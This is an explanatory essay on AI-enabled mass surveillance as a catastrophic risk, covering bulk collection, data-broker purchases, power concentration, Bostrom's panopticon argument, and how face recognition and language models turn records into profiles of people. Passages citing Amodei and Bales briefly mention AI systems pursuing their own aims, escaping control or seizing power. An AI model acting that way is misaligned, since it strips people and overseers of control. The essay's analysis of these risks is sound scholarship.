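# AI Mass Surveillance as a Catastrophic Risk, and Its Relation to Concentrated Power and Civil Liberties

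## What mass surveillance, civil liberties and concentration of power mean

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population, or a large group within it, without prior suspicion of individual members. Governments and companies already hold enormous stores of records of ordinary people's calls, purchases, messages and movements. Analysing these records once took large numbers of people, but AI systems can now do much of the work. These systems include large language models, which learn from text and can summarise, classify and answer questions about documents. People who worry about this take their terms from surveillance law, political science and a branch of philosophy concerned with the survival of humanity, and they often use the same words for different things.

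### Targeted and mass surveillance

A wiretap on a suspect is targeted surveillance. The police must give a judge their reason for suspecting that person and get a warrant before they listen to the calls. Collecting everyone's phone records is mass surveillance, which the United States government began doing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the lawyer Cindy Cohn recount in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026). Almost none of the people whose records it collected were suspected of anything. The records, usually called metadata, contained the two phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

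In *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) calls surveillance targeted when it starts from an existing suspicion of a person or organisation, and untargeted when it does not.

The test works well on the wiretap and the phone records and less well on cases in between. Bulk collection means gathering records about everyone in some category so that somebody can search them later. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) defines it by the share of the records that concern people of no interest to the agency, rather than by the number of records. Suppose the police arrest a terrorist and find an email address on his phone. An agency that saves only the messages to and from that address is doing targeted collection, even if some of the correspondents turn out to be harmless. Saving the email of every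 aol.com customer is bulk collection. Saving every email that contains the word "nuclear" is harder to classify, and the council's report sets no threshold and describes the difference as a matter of degree.

People can still disagree about whether a program counts as mass surveillance. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, partly from internet firms such as Google. The government describes this collection as targeted. The digital-rights group EFF calls it mass surveillance, and the first reason it gives is how broadly the agencies collect.

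Data from mass collection can also be used later for targeted surveillance. The textbook *Digital Threats to Social Movements* gives the example of cameras that photograph every passing number plate. An officer can then search the records for one car.

### Collecting, keeping, analysing, acting

In the number-plate case, someone collects the records, someone keeps them, a person or a program analyses them, and someone acts on the result. Public debate tends not to distinguish these steps.

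People disagree about when collection happens. Many people's traffic shares the same fibre on a modern network, so an agency looking for one person's messages has to run all of it through a machine filter and discard most of it. The National Research Council's committee held that collection occurs only when the agency stores something. The committee also described a rival view, that the intrusion takes place when the agency first captures the signal, even if it then discards it. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the government collects everyone's email while agreeing on all the facts.

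A wiretap starts only after a warrant, but a database of stored records lets an agency look up the calls somebody made last year, before anyone had a reason to care about them. The National Research Council committee concluded that an agency can count on having that history only if it saves records in bulk, with no particular targets in mind. This is a large part of the case for bulk collection. It also alarms critics, because the agency keeps records on people before it suspects them of anything.

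Analysis means using records to reach a conclusion about somebody. In a counterterrorism case, an analyst generally starts with a "seed", such as a phone number from a suspect's handset, looks up the numbers in contact with it, and maps who deals with whom. Much of the material is mundane. The committee's invented table of six calls, for example, includes one that was probably a pizza order. In 2015, when people usually examined the records themselves, the committee also understood from its briefings that analysts never look at most of the records about Americans that foreign-intelligence collection picks up incidentally.

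Acting is whatever follows outside the database: an arrest, a deportation, a refused visa, a quiet word with an employer. Often nothing follows.

The European Court of Human Rights used a slightly different scheme in 2021, when it ruled on Britain's bulk interception of communications. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Court distinguished four stages: intercepting and initially storing messages, applying "selectors" (search terms such as an email address), having analysts examine the results, and keeping and using the finished intelligence. The stages may overlap or come in another order. According to a commentary on the judgment, the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the Court also held that the interference with privacy grows as the process continues. On that reasoning, storing a person's messages is an intrusion, but a smaller one than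 having an analyst read them.

Imprecise terms have caused practical problems in surveillance. A special court oversees some of the domestic work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence. The National Research Council's committee noted that, for several years, some NSA analysts searched the phone-records database without proper authority because the agency and the court understood the word "archive" differently.

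### How records pass from companies to governments

State agencies hold many records on taxes, border crossings, benefits and criminal cases, but companies hold much of the information that would reveal a person's daily life. Telecom firms have call records and the rough location of each phone. Internet firms have messages, searches and photographs. Data brokers buy personal records from many sources, combine them and sell the result to governments and other buyers. Schneier and Cohn, who firmly oppose mass surveillance, write that governments get their mass-surveillance information primarily through private companies.

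Government agencies can get records from a firm by legal compulsion, by paying for them, or because the firm volunteers them. American intelligence agencies call what they get without compulsion "commercially available information". The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* defines this as including data of a type that companies customarily sell to the public or to other non-governmental buyers. The term also covers data that a company knowingly and voluntarily supplies for the government's exclusive use, so some "commercially available" information is not on general sale.

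A phone's location can reach a data broker through a weather app. The app asks for permission to use the location, and the owner agrees, usually without reading the terms. When the app has advertising space to fill, software offers the space to many advertisers at once in an automatic auction, and the offer can include the phone's location and an identifying number. Any company in the auction can save those details. A broker can then collect them, combine them with other data and sell them.

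*Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, describes several ways intelligence services can enter this market. A service can buy whole datasets, or set up a shell company and join the advertising auctions itself. It can also pay for a platform such as Webloc, which searches location data from mobile advertising and which at least three Hungarian intelligence services have used since 2022. The study cites reporting by Netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk on how easily a buyer could get 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including military and intelligence staff.

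In March 2026 Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information. A spokesperson then said that Patel had not said the FBI was buying Americans' location data, as reported in FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* (2026). Even the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it, according to an official review that the campaign group EPIC obtained and described in *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). The office that oversees those agencies did not publish its first report with statistics on the purchases until September 2026. Sherman's *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026) argues that federal police agencies should have to disclose theirs too.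 Members of Congress disagree about whether an agency should need a warrant to buy what it would need a warrant to seize.

In a 2016 passage that FRA reproduces, David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, wrote that a power is a bulk power if it lets the authorities access large quantities of retained data, whether the government or a private company stores the data. The National Research Council's committee counted only what the government itself retains. Anderson's definition seems to be a better fit for a market in which an agency can search a vendor's database without taking a copy.

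### Liberties, checks and power

Civil liberties are an individual's protections against the state. For example, police normally need a warrant to open a suspect's letters. The relevant ones here are privacy, freedom of speech, freedom of association (to join a union, a church or a party) and due process, which obliges the state to follow fair procedures before it punishes anyone. A company that tracks its customers may well harm them, but it has no police force. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that a car-rental firm "can't send armed federal agents to bust down your door".

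A check on power is any person or institution that can refuse, expose, delay or reverse what a ruler does. It can be unofficial, such as a newspaper or a clerk who refuses to carry out an order. Several checks eventually constrained the American phone-records programme. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's interpretation of the law used to justify it, and later that year Congress ended the indiscriminate collection, although Schneier and Cohn point out that the new law still allows a tremendous amount of collection.

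Official overseers do not always have the power to check an intelligence service. Interface surveyed people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies about the services' contracts for commercial data. None of the delegations had binding power to delay or block a contract, and all but one said they do not hear when a service signs a new one. Most respondents said their institutions could not report publicly on how much data the services can access.

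Concentration of power is a shift of control over collective decisions to a small group that others can no longer hold to account. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, is a standard example. Entrenchment is a change that makes those in power much harder to remove. In July 1933, the same government made the Nazi party the only legal one, so that no election could replace it. Concentration and entrenchment often happen together, as they did in Germany, but one can happen without the other. A party that redraws electoral districts to keep its majority with a minority of the votes has entrenched itself without gaining any new power to make laws.

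State capacity is what a government can in practice find out, decide and enforce. Any parliament can vote for an income tax, but collecting it requires knowing what people earn, and a government without payroll records or competent inspectors will raise little. Capacity can serve good or bad ends. A health ministry can use an accurate register of residents to deliver vaccines, and an interior ministry can use it to find the people it wants to deport.

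### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and risk factors

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a large country or of the world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets a higher threshold, using the term for widespread harms that reach about 10 per cent of the world's people and from which humanity can eventually recover. Its historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, and its possible future ones include AI surveillance that gives an authoritarian government control over hundreds of millions of people. Ten per cent of the world is now more than 800 million people, and only India and China have populations that large, so the lower threshold of one large country suits the subject better.

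An existential risk is the chance of an outcome that permanently destroys most of humanity's future prospects. Extinction is the obvious case, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also includes permanent oppression, even if nobody dies of it. Extinction would kill everyone alive and cut off everything people might have gone on to do over thousands of generations, and Ord's definition is based on the second loss. Civilisation could also suffer that loss by collapsing and never recovering, or by ending up in what Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls an "unrecoverable dystopia", which is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord described one version to the interviewer Andy Fitch as "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rises to global power, forces people into extremely constrained lives, and leaves humanity perhaps no way of ever getting out.

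On this definition, a dystopia is an existential catastrophe only if it is "unrecoverable". Stalin's Soviet Union was a dystopia for millions of people, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because it ended. A dictatorship that lasted forever in one country would probably not qualify either, so long as the rest of humanity stayed free. Writers on the subject use "stable totalitarianism" for total control of a population by a regime that lasts for centuries or indefinitely. Such a regime becomes an existential concern when it covers all or nearly all of the world.

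According to an EA Forum entry, Ord also sorts such dystopias by whether none, only some, or most of the people living there want them. A surveillance dictatorship would most naturally belong in the second group, which Ord calls "enforced" dystopias.

Philosophers have not settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice can affect whether oppression counts as an existential catastrophe. If a world dictatorship had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever falling, a good future would still be possible, so humanity's potential would in one sense survive, but nearly all of the future's expected value would be lost.

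A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or worse, but need not be one itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which may not itself end civilisation but can drive states to build and use weapons that could. In the conversation with Fitch, he guessed that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. A risk factor can also be a direct risk. Ord thinks climate change is both, but that it matters more as a risk factor.

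Mass surveillance that uses AI for analysis might be a catastrophic risk in its own right, or even an existential one. It might instead be a risk factor, dangerous mainly because it helps a small group concentrate power and entrench itself, or a serious harm to civil liberties of a kind that free societies have faced before. More than one of these descriptions could be true. Which ones apply depends on how much AI adds to what governments can learn from the records they hold or buy, whether that knowledge lets a ruler disable the people and institutions able to refuse, expose or reverse an order, and whether anyone could remove such a ruler afterwards.

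## Four views of how surveillance relates to catastrophe

Some people who call mass surveillance a catastrophic risk mean that it could ruin a society on its own. Others mean only that it would help a dictator who also had other weapons. Still others consider it a grave harm but not a catastrophe, or see it as a protection against catastrophe. Three tests help compare these views. A danger is a separate catastrophic risk if it can cause catastrophic harm without another catastrophe in between, if it has its own causes, and if it needs remedies beyond the measures used against other risks.

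An engineered pandemic passes all three. The virus kills people directly, it comes from a laboratory, and a missile treaty would not stop it. A faulty missile-warning radar fails. It could help start a nuclear war, but if no war follows, nobody gets hurt. Somebody still has to repair the radar, so a problem can need its own remedy without being a separate risk.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply similar distinctions to AI in general. They write that badly designed systems, malicious users, careless organisations and reckless competition may have different causes and safeguards, and that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. For example, proof that a government can read everyone's messages would not show that it could use them to stay in power for a century.

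### Three cases

Suppose a democracy records everyone's calls, purchases and movements and has AI systems analyse them. The voters approved this, judges check every search, and no official ever misuses the records. People there have lost a good deal of privacy, and some probably watch their words, but it is hard to call that a catastrophe. Surveillance therefore does not seem to be catastrophic simply because it covers everyone. It could still be a catastrophic risk, because no real country can promise that the records will never be misused, and a worse government could win one election and inherit the whole system.

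Next, suppose a general uses a large force of armed drones to seize the capital. Drones do not refuse orders, so the general needs little help from soldiers or police. The coup is a disaster for the country, but it involves no surveillance, so a country could delete all its databases and still be exposed to this kind of takeover.

The last case is a government that has ruled for sixty years and reads everyone's messages. When three people start to plan a strike, it transfers one to another city and cancels the second one's passport. It does nothing to the third, who understands the warning. The country has few political prisoners and has never had a massacre, so it might seem fairly calm to a visitor.

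If the country is large, this harm is catastrophic in scale, and surveillance led to it without a war or coup in between. One could object that the real catastrophe is that nobody can remove the rulers, and that surveillance is only how they brought this about. Much of this disagreement is about words. When a poison stops someone's heart, we usually still call the poison the danger. If oppression is itself the harm, rather than a step towards another one, then surveillance can cause a catastrophe directly.

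There is less reason to think it has causes of its own. The rulers had to want to stay in office, and they needed officials who would cancel the passport. The same desire to stay in office might have led them to buy drones.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment can begin without an acute disaster, and that people could lose control of their future while remaining alive and even prosperous. They mainly have in mind humanity handing its decisions to AI systems, whereas some humans are still in charge in the sixty-year regime. In either case, if the loss is gradual, there may never be a day when everyone sees that something terrible has happened.

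### Surveillance as a separate risk

The argument that surveillance is a separate risk has four premises. AI lets a government understand what everyone is saying and doing, most of which it could previously only store. The government can then find its opponents before they organise and deal with each of them quietly. A regime that does this may last for generations, which would be a catastrophe even without a war. Defences against other dangers, such as pandemics, military coups or AI systems that escape control, would not prevent any of this.

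"The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the second premise in unusually concrete terms. The essay is about what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are better than Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as millions of copies. Amodei thinks such systems could probably break into any computer and make sense of all the messages they found. A government could then list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so, and suppress disloyalty before it spread. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which outsiders would know to respond.

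Surveillance seems to lead to catastrophe only through power that came from somewhere else. A ruler with a list of dissidents can have them arrested only if the police obey, and a ruler who can count on that already has a great deal of power. A hobbyist with the same list might blackmail people and ruin lives, but would not become a dictator.

A defender of the argument can reply that nuclear weapons are also useless without missiles and crews willing to launch them, yet we still count nuclear war as a risk of its own. Almost every government already has police but may not know where to send them, and in that case surveillance could change the outcome.

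This is a good reply for countries where officials will follow orders, but it does not help much where they might refuse. The nuclear comparison is also strained, because a warhead kills the people beneath it whoever is in office, while a database does nothing until somebody acts on it.

### Surveillance as part of concentrated power

Several writers on AI risk treat surveillance as one way a small group might take or keep power. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, groups it with technologies of persuasion and control. On this view, the catastrophe is that a few people hold power that nobody else can take back. Surveillance helps them alongside force and propaganda, but force can sometimes be enough without it, as in the drone coup. Surveillance is therefore a risk factor, or a tool, rather than a separate risk.

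*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an early and fairly full account of how surveillance could contribute to catastrophe. It distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse of AI, such as a terrorist making a virus, from "top-down" misuse by governments and companies, which includes surveillance. It warns that persuasive AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could together allow small groups to lock in their control of society. On surveillance in particular, it argues that totalitarian states have had to enlist millions of citizens as willing functionaries, but that if AI can collect information about people, process it and act on it, an ever smaller group could control everybody else.

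Amodei's January essay has a similar structure, despite the passage about lists of dissidents. He sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five kinds: systems that pursue their own aims, people who use AI for destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. He puts surveillance under seizing power, along with fully autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, he stresses that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be.

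He also ranks the possible culprits, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls this reasoning strange, because Amodei treats China's surveillance state as a reason to help the American government with weapons while conceding that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it. Amodei's essay does contain an answer. A country well ahead in powerful AI might dominate all the others, and the world could end up with a single dictatorship. Even if several powers held one another in check, each could repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the harm would spread over much of the world without any conquest. These dangers may not justify arming one side, since Amodei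 admits that the weapons could also be used against that side's own people.

The best argument against treating surveillance as just a part of concentration of power is that it needs different remedies. In the January essay, Amodei says that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. For autonomous weapons and strategic advice, which have legitimate uses in defence, he calls instead for scrutiny and guardrails. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he wrote later in 2026, proposes that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the law should ban their use inside the United States. For surveillance, it proposes stopping agencies from buying, for bulk analysis, the data that Americans share with private companies. Neither remedy would address the other risk; an off switch for drones, for example, would not prevent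 an agency from buying a year of location records.

Treating surveillance as a mere tool could therefore lead people to overlook it. Those on guard against a seizure of power tend to look for troops, emergency decrees and cancelled elections, and they might not notice a surveillance system that a legislature had built lawfully over twenty years for reasons that were good at the time.

One reply, suggested by the radar example, is that something can need its own remedy and still matter only because of what it leads to. Ord classes war between great powers chiefly as a risk factor, even though diplomats and treaties address it specifically. This reply seems right about classification, but it gives no reason to spend less on the remedy.

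For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated centralisation of power through AI, the risk to which surveillance would contribute, among the five most severe. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, they gave it on average a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues stress that this figure is an average of opinions, not a measured frequency. It also covers power centralisation as a whole, so it does not show how much of the danger the experts attributed to surveillance.

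### Surveillance as a grave harm short of catastrophe

Someone can accept the whole civil-liberties case against mass surveillance without calling the surveillance catastrophic. People lose their privacy, some lose a job or their freedom because of a mistake or an official's grudge, and others stop saying what they think. These harms are wrong, but they fall on people one at a time, and courts and legislatures can stop them, as Congress did when it ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. The United States has had mass surveillance for a quarter of a century and still changes its government by election. On this view, the word "catastrophe" should be kept for pandemics and nuclear wars, and courts should weigh and limit surveillance, as the European Court of Human Rights did with Britain's interception programme.

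The weak point of this argument is its examples, which come from countries where judges, newspapers and legislatures were still working. A surveillance state might disable those institutions. Congress ended a programme in 2015, but that is little evidence of what a legislature could do if the executive were closely watching all its members.

Whether surveillance counts as a catastrophic risk also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues told their experts to count as catastrophic any harm involving more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms and privacy. By that standard, surveillance could be catastrophic without killing anyone. Someone who holds the more modest view may answer that the standard is too loose, since one severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues concede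 that their levels may not match, but their concern is that the scale ranks some harms too low. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

Grey and Segerie class AI surveillance on a huge scale as a catastrophic risk, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential one. A democracy that collects too many phone records fits neither category. The view that surveillance is a grave but limited harm is most convincing for such a democracy, because voters can still remove the government, but it hardly applies to the regime that has lasted sixty years.

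The view also considers surveillance in isolation, but harms that are not catastrophic individually might be catastrophic together. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets out this possibility in three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm; these harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would cause alone; and the total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

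Bales's list of harms includes cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the use of AI to monitor people and make inferences about them. Monitoring and inference reinforce each other. For example, once software can infer someone's mental health from social media posts, companies and governments have more reason to collect those posts.

Surveillance and disinformation may interact, doing more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance alone would do 2 units of harm and disinformation alone would do 3, but that together they would do 9. Preventing only the surveillance would then avert 6 units, three times the harm it would do alone. Preventing only the disinformation would avert 7. These add up to 13, more than the total harm, so there is no sensible way to say what share of the 9 units is due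 to surveillance. When risks interact like this, it is more useful to ask how much better off people would be without surveillance than whether surveillance is a separate risk.

According to Bales, the harms interact because some of them weaken a society's ability to cope with the rest. Unemployment and inequality breed unrest. Repeated emergencies exhaust governments. Rich people who can buy their way out of trouble have less reason to fix it, and disinformation makes it harder for everybody else to agree on what is wrong. Surveillance plays no part in these mechanisms, but it appears later, in one of Bales's three routes from accumulated harm to catastrophe. In that route, autocrats with autonomous armies and surveillance technology gain unprecedented power, and weakened institutions fail to stop them. In the other two, people gradually hand over control to AI systems, or AI systems seize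 it. The polycrisis model is therefore close to the view that surveillance is a tool of concentrated power, but it also explains how earlier harms give autocrats the chance to gain that power.

Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation of AI, which would prevent other harms. A government worn down by unemployment and cyberattacks might also be too weak to run a surveillance state. Bales suggests that this weakness could open the way for a coup, whose leaders would then build a strong state. That is possible, but it requires a long chain of events, and he calls all three routes speculative. He aims to show that they are plausible enough to explore.

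### Surveillance as protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that watching everyone might one day save civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls cannot be put back once drawn, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

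His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have confiscated all the glass, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other physicists would have found it.

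The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is the one we live in, and he gives it three features:

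- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned crimes virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have a wide variety of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

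If someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city, governments could restrict the materials, but that fails when everybody already owns them. They could threaten punishment, but some people would not care. They could also try to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom's rough calculation suggests that halving that number might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

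The reason is that nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. It might be one, a hundred or many thousands. Suppose this critical number is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range, from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on. Halving the number of dangerous people lowers it by about three-tenths of one range on a logarithmic scale. If there are between three and six ranges, halving would bring the number of dangerous people below the critical number in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

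The remaining option is preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard could see any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive. When something looks suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officers.

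Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of what the tags would have cost in 2019. Bostrom adds that at that price the system would plausibly pay for itself through lower spending on police, courts and prisons.

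He also thinks a society might drift most of the way there without any emergency, because people keep accepting monitoring that is convenient or profitable. Advertisers want to target ads, the public wants the police to catch child abusers, and each step makes the next one easier. On this view, a surveillance system can be built without anyone seeking power, even if someone has to seek power before it becomes a means of oppression.

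A government that waited for a black ball to appear might have only hours or days to respond, too little time to build such a system. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intends to activate it. As safeguards, several independent parties might have to consent before the system could run, and each official might see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a hasty one in a crisis.

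Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than people often assume. He says he has given a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh, and he does not judge the overall balance. A commenter made this point in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, and the essay's author admitted to some sloppy wording. Bostrom's argument also applies mainly to threats from individuals and small groups. Where the danger is that one state will attack another first, he thinks stronger control over citizens might well make matters worse.

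The need for a panopticon depends heavily on how many people would use a black ball. Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and those who do may not be skilled in biology. Terrorists with political aims may be open to a bargain. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon, which would be over eight thousand people worldwide. That is far too many if the weapon can be made from glass and a battery, but if it takes a laboratory and a trained team, very few people might have both the desire and the skill to make it.

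Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies to show in advance where the dangerous ones lie, and trying to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's figure of 5 or 10 per cent counts against the second proposal. But that figure depends on assuming almost complete ignorance about how many people a given technology would require, and a good map would reduce that ignorance. If a weapon needed several hundred separate attackers, halving the residual might help a great deal.

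A more serious problem is that the wrong people could capture the system. A tag that reveals someone building a bomb can also reveal someone organising a strike. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the cameras would record everything else as well, and he says that further study is needed on how likely the safeguards are to work in practice. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that governments afraid of terrorists with AI might turn to intense surveillance and keep the technology for a trusted minority, and that this overcorrection could pave the way for an entrenched totalitarian regime. Amodei makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, saying that overreacting to AI-driven terrorism "could lead us down the road to an autocratic surveillance state".

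The two dangers also differ in how reversible they are. By Bostrom's reckoning, the death of 15 per cent of humanity would be more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a share of population. The survivors could still rebuild, whereas a world dictatorship equipped with the panopticon might be permanent. Someone mainly concerned with existential risk could therefore reasonably refuse the trade, unless the black ball threatened to kill everyone or end civilisation for good.

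Narrower monitoring might provide much of the protection at less risk, because it would single people out for what they handle or have done and leave nearly everyone else alone. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine, and that certain laboratories could run background checks on their staff. He also mentions a partial panopticon in which only "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags. This would be targeted surveillance if there were real grounds for listing each person. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that AI companies check who their customers are before giving them access to dangerous capabilities.

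Bostrom replies that they cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while. He may be right that they won't last in biology. The cost of synthesizing genes has halved about every fifteen months, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors, and desktop machines could let buyers avoid suppliers' current screening. But a regulator can still track machines and chemical supplies for as long as people need them. The case for watching everybody becomes strong only if someone finds a weapon that people can make from household items.

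## How AI turns collected records into knowledge about people

An official learns very little from stored photographs, calls and messages until somebody identifies the people in them and works out what those people were doing. AI has changed some steps of this work more than others.

### From a face to an alert

Suppose a street camera films a woman walking into a union hall. A police officer who wanted her name would once have shown the picture to colleagues or looked through photographs of known people. Face-recognition software converts the picture into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person give similar lists, so the software looks for the closest list in a database of named photographs. Voice recognition works in much the same way. Number plates are easier because the software only has to read the characters and look up the owner.

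Face recognition requires someone to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Requiring closer similarity produces fewer wrong names but misses more people. Unlocking a phone takes a single comparison, but identifying a stranger can mean searching millions of records, and each comparison is another chance for a mistake.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has used an app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the border agency's systems send back possible matches with biographical details, according to *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in the AI inventory of ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The fingerprint search alone covers more than 320 million identities, Reason reports. DHS writes of "possible matches", but ICE has called the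 app's results a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The article also describes a border official's testimony that the app gave two different wrong names for one detained woman.

Once the officer has a name, it can be linked to other records. A clerk used to pull the files and decide whether the Maria Lopez on a tax return was the same person as the M. Lopez-Garcia on a lease. Software can now score millions of such pairs on how well the names, birth dates and addresses match. Language models can help by extracting these details from ordinary prose. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes how ICE officers had trouble getting usable addresses out of criminal records and warrants. ELITE, a system made by the data-analysis company Palantir, now uses language models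 to extract them. A wrong link can do lasting damage because it can put a stranger's conviction in someone's file, and every later step relies on that file.

Software can guess at facts about people that no record contains. An analyst might once have charted who called whom and guessed at the rest, but software can make similar guesses about everyone at once. Two phones that spend every night at one address probably belong to a couple, and a woman who visits the union hall each Tuesday is probably a member. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes SKYNET, an NSA programme used in Afghanistan and Pakistan that analysed the call metadata of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. Because such guesses rely on similarities between people's records, they may confuse a reporter who interviews militants with a courier who works for them,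 since both can have much the same pattern of calls.

Working out what people were saying used to require a person to listen or read. Keyword filters reduced the work, but a filter for "strike" picks up messages about baseball and misses "nobody's coming in on Monday". A language model can usually identify which messages are about a labor strike, and it can summarize a month of messages in a paragraph. ICE has used a language model on its public tip line since May 2025. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and suggests a category from a fixed list. Staff previously reviewed and sorted tips by hand.

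Searching a database used to require knowing its structure and a formal query language, or waiting for a specialist who did. A language model can turn a question such as "who at the bus depot has talked about stopping work this month?" into a set of searches, run them and read the results. But an official who could not have written the searches is also unlikely to notice when the model has searched for the wrong thing.

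Finally, software can do all of this before anyone asks. A guard watching forty screens misses most of what happens on them, and a watchlist identifies only the people already on it. An automated system can compare each new record with a rule or a learned pattern and alert an officer when one matches. The officer then suspects someone because of the alert, whereas with a wiretap the suspicion comes before the monitoring.

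### Surveillance and spying

Most of the records in the earlier steps show what people did. The summaries show what they said, and Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, treats this as the important difference. He asks the reader to imagine hiring a private detective. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective who spies on them plants a bug and reports the conversations. (Most writers use "surveillance" for both.)

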